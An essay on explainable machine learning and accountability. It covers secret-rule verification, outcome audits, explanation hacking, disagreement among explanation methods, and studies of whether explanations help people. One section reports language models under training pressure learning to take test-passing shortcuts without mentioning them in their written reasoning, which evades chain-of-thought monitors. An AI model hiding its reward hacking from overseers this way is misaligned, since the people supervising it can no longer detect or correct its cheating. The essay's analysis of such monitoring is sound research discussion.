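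These rules all require somebody at the lender to know enough about the model to give the applicant a true answer, but none requires her to understand the whole model. Zhu and colleagues hold that the understanding needed for accountability depends on a person's responsibility, and that ignorance doesn't necessarily excuse an organisation that had a duty to find out. The epistemic and social goals are therefore partly separable in practice for an applicant, but the law prevents the lender from separating them.

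### Checking a rule that stays secret

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Experts can't always tell from code how a program will behave, and the public can't tell whether the published code is the code that ran. Publication may also be unnecessary, because an organisation can use cryptography to prove certain facts about a rule while keeping it secret.

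Kroll and colleagues were especially interested in procedural regularity, which means, roughly, that an organisation fixes its rule in advance and applies the same rule to everyone. For a lender, their method would work like this:

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender combines its rule with a long random number and publishes a short code computed from the two. This is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the lender can't later find a different rule that fits it. The code works like a sealed envelope left in public view.
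2. When the lender refuses an applicant, it also gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the sealed rule, applied to her data, produces a refusal.
3. She, or a charity acting for her, uses a program to check the proof against the published code.
4. If a regulator wants to know whether the rule is lawful, the lender opens the envelope for the regulator alone. A more respectable rule wouldn't match the code.

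The second step sounds impossible, but a simpler calculation shows how someone can check arithmetic on hidden numbers. Suppose the invented lender keeps secret the weights in its formula, 2 for income and 1 for credit use. One standard scheme seals a weight w with a random number r:

C(w, r) = gʷ × hʳ

Here g and h are public numbers, and after every multiplication people keep only the remainder from dividing by a very large prime. The applicant has an income of 30 (in thousands of pounds) and uses 50% of her credit limit. She takes the two sealed weights, raises the first to the power 30, and divides it by the second raised to the power 50:

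C(2, r₁)³⁰ ÷ C(1, r₂)⁵⁰ = C(30 × 2 − 50 × 1, 30r₁ − 50r₂) = C(10, 30r₁ − 50r₂)

She has now calculated a sealed version of her score without seeing either weight. The lender tells her the score, 10, and the value of 30r₁ − 50r₂, and she checks that sealing these numbers gives the same result.

This calculation still reveals too much. Another applicant, with an income of 50 and credit use of 40%, would score 60. If the two applicants shared their figures, they could solve 30a − 50b = 10 and 50a − 40b = 60 to find that the weights are 2 and 1. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing only that a score is below 40.

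An applicant who checks such a proof knows that the lender didn't change its rule after seeing her name, although she knows nothing about how the model works. This is good evidence that people can hold a lender to account for consistency without understanding its model. But a lender that refuses everyone from one part of town can prove that it does so consistently. The proof also wouldn't reveal an error in her recorded income unless she checked the data herself.

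Kroll and colleagues recognised that consistency doesn't guarantee fairness, and discussed how designers could build in other properties that people can verify. A lender might prove, for example, that its rule never uses ethnicity, but the rule could still combine other inputs that serve the same purpose. Whoever decides whether the sealed rule is acceptable still has to know something about what it contains.

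### Auditing outcomes

An auditor can also ignore the rule and study what happens to people. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 360 of 1,000 from another. If both groups had the same chance of refusal, a gap this large would occur only about four times in 1,000. The auditor can then compare applicants with similar finances to see whether finances account for the gap. She needs a lot of data for this, but she doesn't need to examine how the model works.

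Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate extra care. As Smart and Kasirzadeh recount, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so they had to be sicker to get the same help. Anyone who could compare the scores with health records had strong grounds for demanding an answer from the hospitals or the algorithm's developers, even without knowing how the algorithm worked.

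The comparison didn't explain the disparity. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost and used this as a measure of what they needed. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To find the fault, investigators had to know what the algorithm was designed to predict, which somebody could have written in one sentence. They didn't have to know how it combined hundreds of details to make the prediction.

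An audit can give people grounds to question an organisation, but they may need to know something about the model to judge the answer or say what the organisation should change. Audits are also of limited use to a single applicant, because one refusal doesn't show a pattern. Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that experts who assess a system for bias have to make normative judgements about what bias and fairness are. People can agree that the gap between the two groups is 6 percentage points, but they may disagree about which financial differences the auditor should adjust for. If low incomes in one group result from discrimination by employers, adjusting for income removes part of the gap that some people want the lender to answer for.

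### Reasons that predict decisions

Zerilli argues that a brief explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model works internally. When a council bans tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the councillors, not for scans of their brains. We can't follow how a human brain or a large neural network works, and Zerilli thinks it makes little sense to demand much more of one than of the other when they do the same job.

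A good explanation of this kind has to be short and let people predict what the system will do in other cases much better than chance. Researchers found that they could predict the output of one US risk assessment tool from a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables. In another case, an explanation showed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Snow isn't a feature of wolves, so anyone could see that this was a bad reason without tracing the network's calculations.

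For many complaints, this supports separating the epistemic and social goals in practice, but an explanation can predict a decision without identifying what produced it. Zerilli and Rudin disagree about explanations that cite race when a model uses only age and criminal history. Rudin objects that such explanations misdescribe the model. Zerilli calls them somewhat misleading but still valuable if they predict the model's scores accurately.

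Which of them is right depends on the accusation. It could be true that the organisation's decisions fall more heavily on one race, and the explanation would help someone notice this. But if that person accused the organisation of using a model that takes race into account, the accusation would be false, and the organisation could prove it. Someone who has only the predictive explanation can't tell which accusation to make, and might lose a good case by making the wrong one.

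Zerilli also accepts that some complaints require more knowledge. If a system relies on a baffling correlation, a reviewer may know the system's reason without knowing how to interpret it. In the asthma and pneumonia case, the missing knowledge was about hospitals, not about the model. Engineers who want to fix a malfunction, by contrast, may need to understand the system in detail.

The comparison with officials is also limited because a councillor can describe her own reasons and be questioned about them, while a model's explanation is produced by someone else. Zerilli points out that these systems have no deceptive motives of their own, but the people who choose the explanation may.

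### Arguing with the rule

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher, argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. They need explanations before a decision so that they can plan, and afterwards so that they can identify mistakes or unfairness and hold someone responsible. On this view, people need to know how an institution's rules lead to decisions and what is supposed to justify those rules.

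A lender might refuse a loan to an applicant whose income fell while she was on maternity leave. The lender's letter gives "income" as the reason, her record is correct, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the lender treated her like everyone else. She could reasonably object that the model averages income over the last twelve months, but only if she knows that it does, and she can't learn this from the letter or the proof. An audit might reveal that the lender refuses many new mothers, but she couldn't carry one out herself.

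Vredenburgh's argument shows that people sometimes have to know a rule to argue against it, but not that they have to know the whole model. The applicant needs to know about the twelve-month average, but she could make her case without knowing how several hundred decision trees use it.

Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computational systems to exercise power must do so legitimately and with proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that they are doing so. Lazar concludes that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them, to the community and not only to the people affected.

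Lazar's view challenges the idea that people can get what they want without an explanation. If an official uses a secret system and happens to treat everyone fairly, everyone gets the right result, but the official still falls short on this view because nobody outside can tell. Test results and audits may help the public tell whether the results were right, but they wouldn't show whether the official had the authority to use the system.

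Pamuk gives the example of the US State Department, which announced in March 2025 that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Even if every revocation had been correct, the public could not have known. But much of what people needed to know was separate from the model's calculations, including which statements counted as support, what evidence there was against each student, and whether an official had read the posts.

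Pamuk also doubts that more technical disclosure would give citizens much power. Most people can't interpret the details of a model, so they have to rely on experts, who often work for the companies that design the systems. People would then need a way to hold the experts accountable too. Pamuk wants governments to justify a system's goals, how well it meets them, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Citizens could debate these without following the model's calculations.

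One of Pamuk's cases is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the exams. It relied partly on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had recommended. After protests, the government dropped it within days. The protesters had a strong objection once they knew that other pupils' results in earlier years could lower their own grades. Very few of them can have studied the statistics. This is probably the best evidence that accountability can require some knowledge of a model but not much, though the government's fear of angry parents also helped.

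Pamuk is more critical of counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice of the European Union thought might be enough for CK. A child protection system might tell parents what they must do to get their child back, such as moving house, giving up alcohol or having mental health treatment. This advice gives them a way to reach their goal, but it also gives the state power over how they live. They still can't question whether the advice makes sense.

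This is a serious problem when a counterfactual is only a list of instructions, but a counterfactual can also be grounds for a complaint. "You would have passed if you had been a man" is useless as advice, but it may be all a woman who was rejected needs to sue. Designers who want to help people plan usually leave out things people can't change, so their explanations may omit what someone needs to contest a decision.

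### Answers outside the model

Even a complete account of a model can leave out the most important part of an explanation. Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and someone explains that this is because she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. She may have, but that doesn't explain her grade, because several students could have written exams like that. Mary got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher had allowed only one A.

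Smart and Kasirzadeh call an explanation socio-structural when it refers to the institutions, norms and distribution of resources that shape a model's outputs. They imagine a hiring model that favours men for senior jobs. A feature importance method reports that one man's ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to his score, while one woman's seven years added 0.2. Investigators then discover that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a long career break. Among the candidates, 40% of the women have had breaks, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, averaging one year. The average deductions are therefore:

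Women: 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10

Men: 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The deduction is the same for anyone with the same break, but the average deduction is ten times larger for women than for men. People can read the deduction from the model. To explain the tenfold difference, they also have to know that women do more of the childcare, which the model contains no information about. Similarly, nothing in the hospital algorithm showed that Black patients' costs were low because they had worse access to care.

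A model can also describe an unjust society correctly. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh use Paola Lopez's distinction between data that misrepresent people because of inequality and data that accurately reflect inequality. Lopez's example is the Austrian employment service, which used an algorithm to predict people's chances of finding work. The algorithm counted being a woman, having care responsibilities and being a citizen of a non-European country as disadvantages. The service gave no support to people with chances of at least 66%, because it expected them to manage alone, or to people with chances below 25%, because they were unlikely to succeed.

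If employers discriminate against women, a lower prediction for women may be accurate, and making the model more accurate wouldn't remove the difference. The predictions also don't determine who should get help. The service could have used the same numbers to give more support to the people with the worst chances. Anyone who wants to hold the service accountable for leaving those people out needs to ask why it chose that policy, and they couldn't learn that from the model's weights.

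Smart and Kasirzadeh claim only that socio-structural explanations are sometimes necessary. Their examples justify that claim and show that someone can understand a model and still be far from able to hold its owner to account. The examples don't show that accountability requires less knowledge overall, since finding out why certain patients had low costs is at least as difficult as studying an algorithm.

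These explanations also carry a risk for accountability. A company might be glad to attribute its results to centuries of injustice, because a regulator can't hold society to account. That explanation could be true and still not excuse the company. Somebody decided to predict costs instead of illness, and a regulator could ask who made that decision, what they knew about unequal access to care, and whether they had ever compared the scores with patients' health. The answers are more likely to be in the developers' emails than in the model.

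## Whether an explanation produced for accountability stays accurate

A company that expects questions from a regulator has a reason to explain itself accurately, because a false explanation might lead to a fine. It also has a reason to prefer explanations that don't prompt further questions. Whether an explanation can serve the social goal and still be accurate depends partly on which motive is stronger.

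Sullivan's Amazon example shows how a company can choose explanations without aiming for accuracy. Amazon can test several notes about why it recommends a product, each beginning with "because", and survey shoppers about their trust or count their purchases. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 shoppers buy the product after reading an accurate note, and 60 after reading an inaccurate one. The company will keep the inaccurate note without comparing it with the model. It could even write a successful note about a model that nobody understands.

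Sullivan considers the objection that a note like this is not an explanation, and replies that computer scientists use "explanation" for things with many different functions, so it is better to identify the functions than to correct the usage. This fairly describes what companies do, but a shopper who reads "because" will probably take it as a claim about why she is seeing the product.

Trust is a very different social goal from accountability, because a shopper who trusts the shop more is less likely to question it. Explanations might therefore be more accurate when they have to satisfy a regulator or a suspicious customer.

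### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations are least useful in adversarial contexts, where the parties' interests conflict. When a team is fixing its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use its explanation to accuse it of discrimination.

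Their argument has four steps:

1. A complicated model has no uniquely correct account of how much each input contributed to a decision.
2. Anyone who produces an explanation therefore has to make choices, including the method, its settings, the comparison data and even which of several equally accurate models to use.
3. These choices can change the explanation, and outsiders have no principled way to show that a reasonable choice was wrong.
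4. The company makes the choices, so it can pick an explanation that suits it.

Bordt and colleagues support the second and third steps with small experiments. On a standard set of German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another kind that made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the same prediction depending on which model made it.

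Using breast cancer records, researchers trained one classifier to 96% accuracy and another of the same type on randomly assigned diagnoses, so the second had no real pattern to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Each set of explanations could have been faithful to its own model, but a patient couldn't have told from her explanation whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

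The more than 100 counterfactuals for one person are all true statements about what would have changed the decision, so the argument is strongest as a warning about which ones are selected.

For example, the applicant refused by the invented lender could have got her loan by earning more, using less of her credit limit, or both. Suppose her income is low because she was on maternity leave, and the lender knows that a letter about income might lead to a complaint. It can instead tell her to reduce her credit use to 20%. This advice is accurate and helpful, but it directs her away from the role her income played in the refusal, which she would need to know about to hold the lender to account.

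### How often explanation methods disagree

A company has more freedom to choose which explanation it gives if different methods often produce different ones. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists mostly compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

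Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Suppose one method lists credit use, income and missed payments as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another lists income, credit use and length of residence. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two of three features. Rank agreement is 0, because no feature is in the same position in both lists. They also used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put all the features in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the orders are reversed.

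They then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets:

| What the model classified | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Defendants, using seven facts about each | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants |
| News articles, using their words | Most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words |
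| Photographs, divided into regions | LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Two methods that measure a model's sensitivity to small changes had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Disagreement also tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. This is a problem for accountability, because people are most likely to need an explanation method when a model is large and complicated.

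But disagreement doesn't prove that any method is inaccurate. One interviewee complained that, for the same refused loan, one method gave a bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. Both could be right because, as with the two versions of SHAP, the methods can measure different things. In the earlier model, the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and the average score is 0. A person with x = 1.5 scores 1.75, so SHAP gives her input +1.75 because her value puts her that far above average. The slope at that point is −1, so a method based on slopes gives her input a negative number because raising x further would lower her score.

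The users did not generally treat them as different questions. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the slope-based methods in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition.

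Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five didn't know how to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. These people had no obvious motive to mislead anyone. Still, a data scientist who expects her model to ignore race and picks whichever explanation looks right to her may discard the one that would have shown her that the model uses race.

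A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), trained models so that different explanation methods would agree more about them, which let engineers control the amount of disagreement. This could leave a company with fewer convenient explanations to choose from. However, greater agreement is not evidence that the remaining explanations are faithful, because the methods could share the same bias.

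### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) use the title phrase for misuse of the freedom to choose between explanations. They discuss recourse explanations, which tell people what they could feasibly change to get a better decision. In one of their examples, a lender could explain a refused loan in terms of either retirement or debt. They compare explanation hacking with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the statistically significant results.

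A little arithmetic shows why the comparison is apt. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "discovery" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose a lender would rather not mention neighbourhood. If it has ten reasonable ways to produce an explanation, and each has an independent 30% chance of leaving neighbourhood out, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. (Real methods are not independent of one another, so the true figure would probably be lower.)

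But a p-hacked discovery is often false, whereas a hacked explanation may be true. Other scientists can expose p-hacking by repeating the experiment and failing to find the effect, but a critic who repeats the lender's calculation will get the same answer the lender did. To detect the hacking, she would have to know about the nine explanations that the lender didn't send.

Hacking of this kind also leaves the model unchanged. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could go further and build a discriminatory model that looks harmless in LIME or SHAP explanations. Mattioli and colleagues warn more generally of "fairwashing", which is possible because any explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out.

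Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to aim at understanding instead of feasible advice. This would help the invented lender's applicant. If she knows the formula and the pass mark, she can work out every counterfactual, and the lender can't hide the ones about income. In this case the lender would serve the social goal better by putting the epistemic goal first. This would help her less if the model were an ensemble of several hundred trees, because somebody would have to simplify it for her and could hack the simplification.

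Recourse explanations can also become inaccurate without anyone manipulating them. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) found in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that when many applicants follow the advice, their behaviour can change the data, and the advice may no longer work once the lender retrains its model on the new data.

Suppose hundreds of applicants cut their credit use to 20%, many of them by moving debt to a card that the lender can't see. Low credit use is then a weaker sign that someone will repay. After retraining its model, the lender might deduct half a point instead of one for each percentage point of credit use, and set a new pass mark of 55. The applicant who earns £30,000 and followed the letter's advice now scores 60 − 10 = 50, so the lender refuses her again. The letter was accurate when the lender sent it, but became inaccurate because it achieved its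 social purpose of helping people change their behaviour.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read it as an explanation of the answer. The model uses this reasoning to produce the answer, so the reasoning can reveal something about how the answer came about. But the reasoning is also part of the model's output, so training can change what the model writes without a matching change in what it does. An explanation method such as SHAP, by contrast, is a calculation that someone runs on the model from outside, so training changes its results only by changing how the model behaves.

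*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. During training, a model can get a high score by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Google penalized shortcuts, and in one training run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

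*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes some of the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though it comes from only one small model.

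If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, a 26% increase means it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall from about 89 to about 80 and wrongly concluded that the model had improved slightly. One who searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have seen a 61% fall and wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot.

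Researchers at OpenAI deliberately studied the same danger in 2025. They used one language model to monitor another's reasoning on programming tasks, and found that this could catch cheating far better than watching only its actions and outputs. The reasoning therefore often reflected what was producing the answers. The researchers then used the monitor's verdicts to train the model. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, however, models under enough pressure learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning, and the overseers could no longer tell that they were cheating.

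Accountability also means that people face consequences for what they say. If a regulator fined lenders for giving bad reasons in their letters but never examined their decisions, the letters would improve faster than the lending. A lender's staff would have to decide to mislead the regulator, but a model can become misleading without deciding to, because training makes outputs that avoid the penalty more common.

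Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A hospital that wants nurses to report medication errors might similarly promise not to punish them for reporting, but it could still discipline a nurse for an error it discovers in another way. People who rely on an account for information should therefore be careful about penalising its contents.

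Written reasoning may also become less informative for reasons unrelated to accountability. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that this can make written reasoning less faithful, though the original report found no sign of this in Astra.

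### Testing an explanation without relying on whoever gave it

Google's researchers could discover the silent shortcuts only because they could detect shortcuts without relying on the reasoning. Auditors can do something similar. Suppose a lender uses a language model to review applications. An auditor takes 100 approved files, adds a note to each saying that another bank refused the applicant, and finds that the model now refuses 40. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of those 40 cases, the other 30 explanations omit something that changed the result.

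Bordt and colleagues recommend direct tests for credit models too. Checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model requires running new cases through the model. An examiner who can do that, they argue, should ignore the company's explanation and look for discrimination herself. They acknowledge that her tests may resemble an explanation method, but the important difference is that she designs and runs them instead of the company. The advice is sensible for an examiner, but an applicant with one letter and no access to the model can't follow it.

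The need for such tests is a strong argument that the epistemic and social goals can be judged separately. If an explanation were accurate whenever it satisfied the people overseeing a model, the 61% fall would have been a success. It was a warning because the researchers could compare what the model wrote with what it did. To decide what counted as a shortcut, they needed some view of what the user wanted. But they could then count the shortcuts the model didn't mention without deciding how bad shortcuts are or who should answer for them.

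These tests are much better at catching false explanations than selective ones. If an auditor confirms that credit use of 20% would have got the applicant her loan, the letter will pass, even though it avoids mentioning income. Scientists deal with p-hacking partly by announcing their analysis before they see the data. A lender could likewise commit to an explanation method before it receives any applications, which would at least stop it from choosing a different method for each awkward case.

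### Incentives and the supply of explanations

Explanations can become more accurate when the people giving them expect to be tested. Suppose that giving the real reason for refusing a loan has a 10% chance of leading to a complaint that costs the lender £2,000, an expected cost of £200. Giving a false reason has a 1% chance of leading to a £10,000 fine, an expected cost of £100, so a lender that cares only about money will lie. If the regulator starts testing explanations against the model and the chance of a fine rises to 5%, the expected cost of lying rises to £500 and the lender will tell the truth. In this example accountability, a social goal, improves accuracy, but only because the regulator can check the explanations.

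Bordt and colleagues also argue that people learn to trust an expert whose explanations they can test and who expects to deal with them again. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and may never approach the lender again. A regulator sees thousands of letters over many years, so it is much better placed to keep a lender honest, and its work would also benefit applicants who never complain.

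But a fine for false explanations doesn't affect which true ones a company offers, or whether it offers any. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* says that explanations for consumers are still rare, perhaps because nobody has found a way to make money from them. It proposes a platform that would combine explanations with targeted advertising, which it calls a double-edged sword. There, the refused applicant might see an advertisement for a debt consolidation company next to the explanation that lower credit use would have got her the loan.

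The advice would still be true if advertisers paid for the explanations, but a person with 100 possible counterfactuals would mostly see the ones that helped to sell something. A researcher who checked every explanation on the platform against the lender's model might find no errors, but she would have to find out who was paying to learn why so few explanations mentioned maternity leave. This is a good reason to study the epistemic and social goals together, even if people can judge accuracy separately.

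## Whether common explanation methods serve the people who ask, and who should choose them

Harding's claim that science's favoured explanations have not served every project is partly empirical. In machine learning, researchers can test it by giving people a task and a popular explanation method, then measuring how well they do the task.

### Data scientists and their own tools

If the methods serve anyone, they should serve data scientists, because people like them write the software. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built those problems into US census data from 1994. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 to 38, the average. A model trained on these data predicted high incomes at 38 because of the altered ages.

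Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then examined the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which is readable because it adds up a separate curve for each input. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found even if the participant just sounded confused about it, but participants still found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" were the same category. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

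Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were rightly less confident in the model, but they were about as willing as the others to say it was ready for use. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they all had access to a tutorial.

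People may take less care over a survey that pays $20 than over a model they have to answer for at work. But some of their reasons for trusting a tool would also apply at work. One participant in the smaller study didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but trusted them because the tool was popular.

This is what Hancox-Li and Kumar feared from plug-and-play software, but it fits less well with their suggestion that the methods favour people who build models, because those people were badly served here too. In the survey, those who used the readable model read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users did, so a better option was available.

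### What an applicant can change

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a list of decisive factors may not tell a refused applicant what to do. Hancox-Li and Kumar draw on their work to argue that applicants often can't change one feature without changing others.

Suppose the invented lender also adds a point for each year an applicant has been in her current job. An applicant with an income of £30,000, credit use of 50% and six years in her job scores 60 − 50 + 6 = 16. She needs 24 more points, so the lender writes to tell her that an income of £42,000 would be enough. Her employer won't give her a rise, so she moves to a company that pays £42,000. Her score is now 84 − 50 + 0 = 34, and the lender refuses her again. The lender described the model correctly, but treated income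 as something she could change without affecting the rest of her score.

The lender also can't learn from the model which change would be easiest for her. An extra £12,000 of income and a 24-point cut in credit use are worth the same number of points, but one might take her five years and the other a month. To give better advice, the lender would have to know about her savings, health and dependants. Many applicants would rather not tell a lender these things, so more helpful explanations may require them to give up some privacy.

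Researchers have also developed fewer methods for applicants. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, matched six families of explanation methods with the people they suit best. Five suit developers, auditors or both, and only counterfactuals suit the people a model judges. This directly supports Harding's remark, though the matches are the researchers' own assessment and were not tested on applicants.

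### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments study people who make decisions with a model's help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. The table gives effects in standard deviations. If people's scores on a task typically vary by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 is about 1 point.

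| Comparison | Effect on performance |
| --- | --- |
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, in studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's answer, not the explanation. The better studies found the least benefit from explanations. The kind of explanation also made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, gave a counterfactual or showed similar examples. This result is an average over many tasks, so one kind could still be better for a particular task.

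*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, is more favourable to explanations. It found that people gained more from working with AI in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, and the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the AI or the person did better alone. Haag compared groups within the same experiments, which is stronger evidence about what explanations add.

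An average can also hide a problem that is important for accountability. Organisations often put a person in charge of a model to catch its mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a loan officer follows 80% of its correct advice and overrules 40% of its wrong advice, so she gets 64 + 8 = 72 cases right. With explanations, she follows 90% of the correct advice but overrules only 30% of the wrong advice, so she gets 72 + 6 = 78 right. She makes more correct decisions overall, but catches six of the model's mistakes instead of eight.

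In two recent experiments, explanations didn't help people catch a model's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice or overruled wrong advice slightly more often overall with explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns that this is not evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on its predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

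Explanations can help when they tell people something they wouldn't have noticed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies on this basis. In one, people tried to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped them. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped. Most people can already tell whether a review is favourable, so highlighting the word "terrible" adds little. The paper rightly recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

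Explanations may also influence how fair people are. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and explanations about fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. However, the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment shows that people respond to being told about bias, but not that an existing method could produce accurate explanations of it.

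### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

We learn little about applicants from these experiments. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) did ask laypeople to assess explanations in written scenarios, such as one where a 67-year-old retiree asks a bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan. But someone can find an explanation satisfying and still not know how to appeal.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that two popular explanation methods, counterfactuals and LIME, are of limited value for contesting decisions. Contesting a decision means arguing that the model was wrong about you as you are, for example because you would have repaid the loan. A counterfactual such as "An income of £45,000 would have been enough" gives an applicant who earns £30,000 no evidence that she would have repaid.

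*Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have confused explaining a decision with enabling people to challenge it. A lender might tell an applicant that her credit history was too short and her debts too high. This satisfies a duty to explain but gives her no way to show that the decision was wrong. The paper argues that people should have access to evidence before they go to court. Even full scrutiny of an algorithm may not be enough, since all six platform cases in the paper included it and still failed on points of legal doctrine.

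Both papers argue from what it means to contest a decision, not from trials with applicants, and they may underrate simple explanations. If an applicant with no debts reads that her debts are too high, she knows at once what to complain about. The papers' argument is more convincing when the facts are right and the dispute is about what the lender should infer from them.

### Ten rejected applicants

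If popular methods serve some people badly, people other than technical experts might need to help choose them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, argue that technical experts working alone can't reliably detect bias. Many researchers want a wider group to discuss whether a bias is unjust and what to do about it. Huang and colleagues think this brings people in too late, because the experts may have missed the bias.

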